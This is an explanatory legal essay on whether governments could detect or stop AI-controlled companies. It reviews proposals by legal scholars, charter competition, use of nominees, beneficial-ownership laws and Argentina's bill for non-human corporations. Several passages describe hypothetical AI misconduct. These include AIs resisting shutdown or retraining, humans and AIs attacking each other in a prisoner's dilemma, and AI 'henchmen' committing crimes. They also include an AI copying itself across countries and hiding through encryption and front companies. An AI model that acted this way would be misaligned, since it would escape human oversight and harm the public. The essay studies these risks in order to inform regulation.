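Several legal scholars accept that AI systems will act without close human control and have proposed ways to govern them. Each proposal contradicts something LoPucki assumes.

Arbel and colleagues name LoPucki as an opponent and say that their proposed A-corp, a human-owned company run by AIs, reverses analyses like his. They deny that such a company has too little to lose, since an AI needs money and computing power whatever its goal is. Each A-corp would be listed in a public registry with an identified human owner, and would act only through a secure digital key. The law would treat anything done with the key as the company's act, so the AIs in charge would have good reason to share it only with software that had the same goals. A-corps that shared it carelessly would lose their money and fail. Copying would also be expensive, because each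 new copy would need some of the company's assets.

The threat of losing its assets deters an entity least when a single act achieves its goal. Shanahan's widget-maker has no use for its money once the factory is running, and an entity whose only purpose is to have someone killed has none once that person is dead. An A-corp also isn't an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense, because its owner can take out the money and close it down. Criminals also wouldn't register. Arbel and colleagues admit that voluntary registration would fail, partly because some customers prefer to deal anonymously, so they want the law to require it and to penalize businesses that deal with unregistered AIs. Their proposal therefore answers LoPucki only if governments could enforce such a law.

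Salib and Goldstein (2026) disagree with LoPucki more sharply in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They want to give advanced AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, which are much the same powers LoPucki fears an AI would get from a company. They agree with him that threats will not work, though for a different reason. The owner of an AI with unwanted goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, so the AI already expects the worst and a further penalty would not deter it.

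Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If one attacks while the other does nothing, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can change this, because each exchange leaves both sides better off and a war would end all future exchanges. They think a bare right not to be shut down would be less reliable, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful, and because it leads to peace only under some assumptions about the payoffs.

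So Salib and Goldstein deny LoPucki's premise that legal powers make an AI more dangerous. They may be right about an AI that wants something it can buy and expects to keep trading for a long time. But LoPucki's terrorist entity has no such reason to keep the peace, and Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are no panacea. Granting rights also wouldn't necessarily stop a government from shutting down a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law already balances one party's rights against another's, and would allow an off-switch even for an AI with rights. Courts can already dissolve companies, even though companies have many rights.

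Abbott and Sarch consider punishing the AI itself. They accept LoPucki's premise that the AI would not be deterred, but argue that punishment could still be useful. Destroying an AI that had committed a crime would cost its developers, owners or users money, which would give others a reason to build and use such systems more carefully. They still reject the idea, because it would require radical changes to criminal law and might encourage people to think that AI deserves rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with broader civil liability. Punishing an algorithmic entity would achieve even less than they suppose, because the entity has no owner to lose money and its initiator has already given it up.

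In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. Such agents would not fit LoPucki's premise about ruthlessness, and deterrence would matter less because they would not weigh the penalty against the profit. The proposal also casts doubt on his assumption that a human in control makes a company safer. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about AI "henchmen" that loyally commit crimes for their employers. A company run by a law-abiding AI with no employer could well be safer than one in which an obedient AI works for a criminal. But an initiator planning a crime would choose a different AI, and the proposal would prevent this only if every suitable model refused to break the law and nobody could retrain it.

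## Why governments might be unable to find or stop algorithmic entities

Bayern wrote in 2015 that legislatures that dislike algorithmic entities can "easily amend the LLC acts". LoPucki replies that such an amendment would achieve almost nothing, because a company can choose which government's company law applies to it.

This choice exists because a business can register in one place and operate in almost any other. Under a rule called the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company registered governs how it is run, wherever it operates. A Delaware company trading in California must obey California's laws on wages and fraud, but Delaware law determines whether it needs a board and what it must reveal about its owners.

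Governments compete to attract companies because registration fees bring in money. This is known as charter competition. In 2004, fees and taxes on companies supplied 27 percent of Delaware's budget. In 1993, the law professor Roberta Romano called this competition the "genius of American corporate law" because it makes states responsive to investors. LoPucki thinks it leads to no meaningful regulation, since companies prefer not to be regulated and can pick the government that regulates them least.

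The place where a company registers determines who may form it, what the police can learn about it and sometimes whether an injured person can collect from its owners. These rules affect outsiders, although defenders of the system say that it affects only a company's owners, directors and officers, who all chose to take part. LoPucki is right that the rules matter most when a company has no people inside it. His argument doesn't depend on a worldwide race, because an initiator needs only one permissive state. It is therefore compatible with Kahan and Kamar's claim in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002) that most American states hardly compete with Delaware.

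### Dispersion

LoPucki argues that algorithmic entities could exist under so many countries' laws that no single government could prevent them. He examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States, chosen for variety, and described the type of company in each that an algorithm could most easily control.

| Jurisdiction and type of company | May two companies own each other? | Who receives the owners' names? | Which humans are required? |
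|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | Nobody | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Weak prohibition | The public | None |
| United Kingdom company | No | The public | One director |
| China LLC | Yes | The government | A director and a supervisor |
| Germany GmbH | Yes | The public | One director |
| Japan LLC | Yes | The government | One representative |
| India limited liability partnership | Yes | The government | Two designated partners |
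| Switzerland LLC | No | The public | A managing director |

These laws are stricter than American ones. All eight jurisdictions require a company to have members or shareholders from the start, which rules out a company with none. But LoPucki reports that in all eight the owner can be another company. Bayern, Burri and colleagues disagree about Germany, writing in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that the member of a single-member company there must be a human being. LoPucki is almost certainly right, since German companies routinely own other German companies. The British and Swiss bans on circular ownership prevent a dyad within either country, but LoPucki argues that the ownership could run through a more permissive country.

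Five of the eight jurisdictions require corporate owners to appoint human representatives. LoPucki thinks nominees, people who lend their names to a company and do as they are told, defeat this safeguard. Supplying nominees is a large business, and two people were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies. The owner can usually dismiss a nominee at will. China and Switzerland are exceptions to his claim that the representatives are mere agents, because a Chinese supervisor serves a fixed three-year term and Swiss managers have duties that the owners cannot take away.

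Requiring a human nominee probably won't restrain an AI, but it gives the police somebody to question. In India, designated partners are personally liable for penalties imposed on the partnership under the partnership statute. LoPucki treats such duties as a formality because they give the partners no control. But a nominee who expected to pay for the company's offenses would have good reason to ask who was sending the instructions.

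LoPucki also concedes that large listed companies would be hard to take over secretly. American law requires anyone who controls more than 5 percent of such a company's shares to disclose their stake. A controlling shareholder with no humans behind it would attract suspicion. He concludes that an algorithmic entity could hide its nature only by committing securities fraud.

### Mobility

A company can change which jurisdiction's law governs it without moving its offices or employees. It can sell its assets to a new company registered elsewhere, merge with a foreign company or, in some places, convert directly into one. LoPucki found that six of the eight jurisdictions he examined offered at least one way for companies to enter and one way to leave, while China and Japan offered neither. He concludes that rules against algorithmic entities could not work until substantially all jurisdictions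 adopted them, which is why the number of holdouts mattered so much in his ten-country example.

Some countries have tried to make companies register where they are really managed. The European Court of Justice weakened this approach in *Centros* (1999), a case about a company that was registered in Britain but did no business there. The company wanted to operate only in Denmark, which had stricter rules on starting capital, and the court held that Denmark had to let it register a branch. California applies some of its own company law to businesses based there, but LoPucki points out that those rules mostly concern relations between shareholders and directors, which hardly matter when software makes all the decisions.

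Changing a company's registration doesn't move its physical property, however. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize property within its borders and set conditions for doing business there. He gives this little weight because governments had generally not used these powers to regulate foreign companies' internal structure.

A 2022 British law requires foreign companies that own British land to register their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them. Companies that don't register have trouble selling or mortgaging the land. An algorithmic entity from the Cayman Islands would face this rule if it bought a house in London, but an online business that held only cryptocurrency would not. An entity's ability to move between jurisdictions is therefore a much greater problem for governments when it owns nothing they can seize.

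### Detection

To enforce a ban, a government would need to know which companies have no human in control. Company registers often don't include this information. They may list only the person who filed the papers, or shareholders that are themselves foreign companies. Delaware collects the names of several people connected with a corporation, but none of them has to know who the beneficial owner is. LoPucki's company, BA 230 Corporation, had no board, and he completed an annual report for it without naming a director. Delaware accepted his payment and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017.

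He also relies on two experiments by the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues, who tested firms that set up companies for clients. In the first, published in 2011, Sharman emailed 54 firms in 22 countries on behalf of a fictitious consulting business and offered no certified proof of identity. Of the 45 firms that gave a valid reply, 28 insisted on such proof and 17 did not. LoPucki reports the 17 as 31 percent, which is their share of all 54 firms, but they were 38 percent of those that gave a valid reply.

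In a second, much larger experiment, Sharman's team sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, which the researchers defined as a government-issued photo document, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. American firms were the least likely to ask for notarized photo identification.

These results are good evidence that anonymous companies were easy to obtain, though they are more than a decade old. They are weaker evidence that an algorithmic entity could stay hidden for years while it banked, paid taxes and dealt with customers. Sharman was also a person with a real driver's license he could show when a bank asked for it.

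LoPucki thinks compulsory disclosure of beneficial owners would probably be the best way to find algorithmic entities. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as a natural person. An algorithmic entity would therefore have to admit that it had none or give a false name, and investigators could question whoever it named. In *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a study of how corrupt officials hide money, Emile van der Does de Willebois and colleagues reported that front men usually confess when the police come. People who will do whatever an anonymous client asks may be just as willing to cooperate with the police. Front men are therefore less useful to an AI than LoPucki suggests.

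### Four reforms and a large assumption

LoPucki says governments would have to make four changes. They would have to regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain software features and checking that developers had installed them. They would also have to ban algorithmic control of companies, make every company reveal its beneficial owners, and trace international payments automatically and in real time.

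LoPucki doubts that governments will make the necessary reforms in time. States want charter fees, and criminals and tax evaders want anonymity. Privacy advocates also oppose disclosure, and limits on AI software could make weapons less effective. Algorithmic entities that were already rich could fund political campaigns against reform, and might claim constitutional protection for interstate trade and equal treatment. He concludes that effective reform requires governments to stop competing to sell charters, which he calls "almost impossible".

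Bayern is right that an amendment would be easy to write. A state could require every LLC to have a human member or manager with the power to overrule its software. But only a federal law would stop founders from registering in another state, and even that would not apply to companies formed abroad or prevent the use of nominees.

The first of the four reforms might make the other three much less important, but LoPucki assumes that it will fail. He suggests that an intelligent program could store copies of itself in several countries and use encryption to avoid detection. He says that predicting whether the program or the governments would win requires a technical analysis outside the scope of his article. That limit is reasonable for an article on company law, but it leaves a large gap in an argument that governments cannot stop these entities. His assumption is most plausible for models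 that anyone can download, and much less plausible for models that developers keep on their own computers, where a government can regulate them more easily.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

LoPucki doubted that Congress would make American companies identify their beneficial owners. Bills to require this had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and he cited an estimate that the 2016 version had a 1 percent chance of passing. That version failed, but its successor, the Corporate Transparency Act, became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill that Congress passed over President Trump's veto.

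The act was stronger than the 2017 bill that LoPucki had called minimalist. That bill would have left the states to collect names, addresses and identity document numbers. Under the act, companies had to report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and include an image of each owner's identity document. Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN expected about 32 million existing companies to file.

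Most companies covered by the Corporate Transparency Act have not had to report their owners since March 2025, when FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States. The rule followed months of conflicting court orders. Companies formed abroad still had to report if they registered to do business in an American state, but they did not have to name American owners. A federal appeals court upheld the act in December 2025. Because the exemption came from a regulation, a later administration could withdraw it without a new act of Congress.

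LoPucki was therefore too pessimistic about Congress but closer to the truth about what would follow. Charter competition doesn't explain the reversal very well, since the reversal came from the federal government, which said it wanted to spare small businesses the burden. The result still benefits algorithmic entities. A dyad formed in Delaware did not have to report, but a Cayman Islands company registered to do business there did. Even the original rules were not written for a company without humans. FinCEN said in its guidance that it expected every company to have at least one individual in substantial control.

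Britain has moved in the other direction. In November 2025 it began requiring company directors and controlling owners to verify their identities. This runs against LoPucki's theory, which predicts that Britain would avoid asking awkward questions because he describes it as a major exporter of companies.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have tried to stop AI from becoming a legal person. A 2022 Idaho law prohibits granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI and in things such as plants, land and bodies of water.

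Neither law mentions who controls a company, so an AI that acts through an ordinary LLC is probably not covered by either. A judge could decide that a company with no people in it was a disguised way of recognizing the AI, but that would be a bold reading of the law.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further. It would bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers, and from owning or controlling property. Software that ran an LLC would arguably control the LLC's property, so the bill might reach a dyad even if the two companies were each other's formal managers. A human director who obeyed the software would be harder to catch. The internal affairs doctrine would also limit the ban on AI managers, because an Ohio court would normally apply Delaware law to decide who may manage a Delaware company.

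### Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

Argentina's government wants to invite such companies in. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 general companies law. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the bill would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run. The corporation could sign contracts and hold assets, and would not need human shareholders. The government hopes to attract AI businesses with this new form, low corporate taxes and a promise not to regulate AI itself.

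This is charter competition much as LoPucki describes it, but the bill would require more human involvement than an American dyad does. Its most autonomous form is modeled on a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which runs by rules written in code and recorded on a blockchain. That form would still need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply.

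Under the bill, the promoter, who sets up the organization, would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Fossaceca, in *Algocracia y DAO*, describes this liability as joint, so a creditor could demand the whole debt from the promoter. Administrators would be liable for harm caused by their own deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power or breaches of the law. The promoter closely resembles LoPucki's initiator, so the bill puts liability on the person he fears will walk away. But harm that the AI causes years later may not count as an obligation at formation.

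A rival bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *RÉGIMEN DE MODERNIZACIÓN SOCIETARIA, JURISDICCIÓN ÁGIL Y RESPONSABILIDAD HUMANA*, would also permit automated companies. It is more explicit about disclosure, listing human responsibility and the identification of the companies' real owners among its subjects.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the government's bill at its first Senate committee hearing in June. He said there was no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe, according to *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026). *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports objections to the bill over liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. The hearing ended without a committee report.

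Twelve more speakers appeared on August 11. The Senado de la Nación's *CON ABOGADOS Y EMPRENDEDORES, CONTINUÓ EL TRATAMIENTO SOBRE LA LEY GENERAL* records that the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen said the bill would serve only to free business owners from liability. The head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit replied that it would preserve and strengthen money-laundering controls. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, warned that founders would keep leaving for places with laws like Delaware's unless Argentina adopted similar rules. LoPucki expected governments to feel this pressure. A week later, officials from two provinces objected that the bill would take over provincial powers, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

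President Javier Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because the authorities would know what they were dealing with. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing an accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law is supposed to prevent. Milei has a point about founders willing to be identified, but a founder with something to hide is unlikely to choose a form that makes the promoter liable without limit when anonymous American LLCs are available.

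The bill still appears to be a proposal as of December 2026. The committee was planning further hearings in late August, and the bill was not among the measures on disability, land and patents that the Senate approved on November 19, according to Política Argentina's *Discapacidad, Tierras y patentes* (2026).
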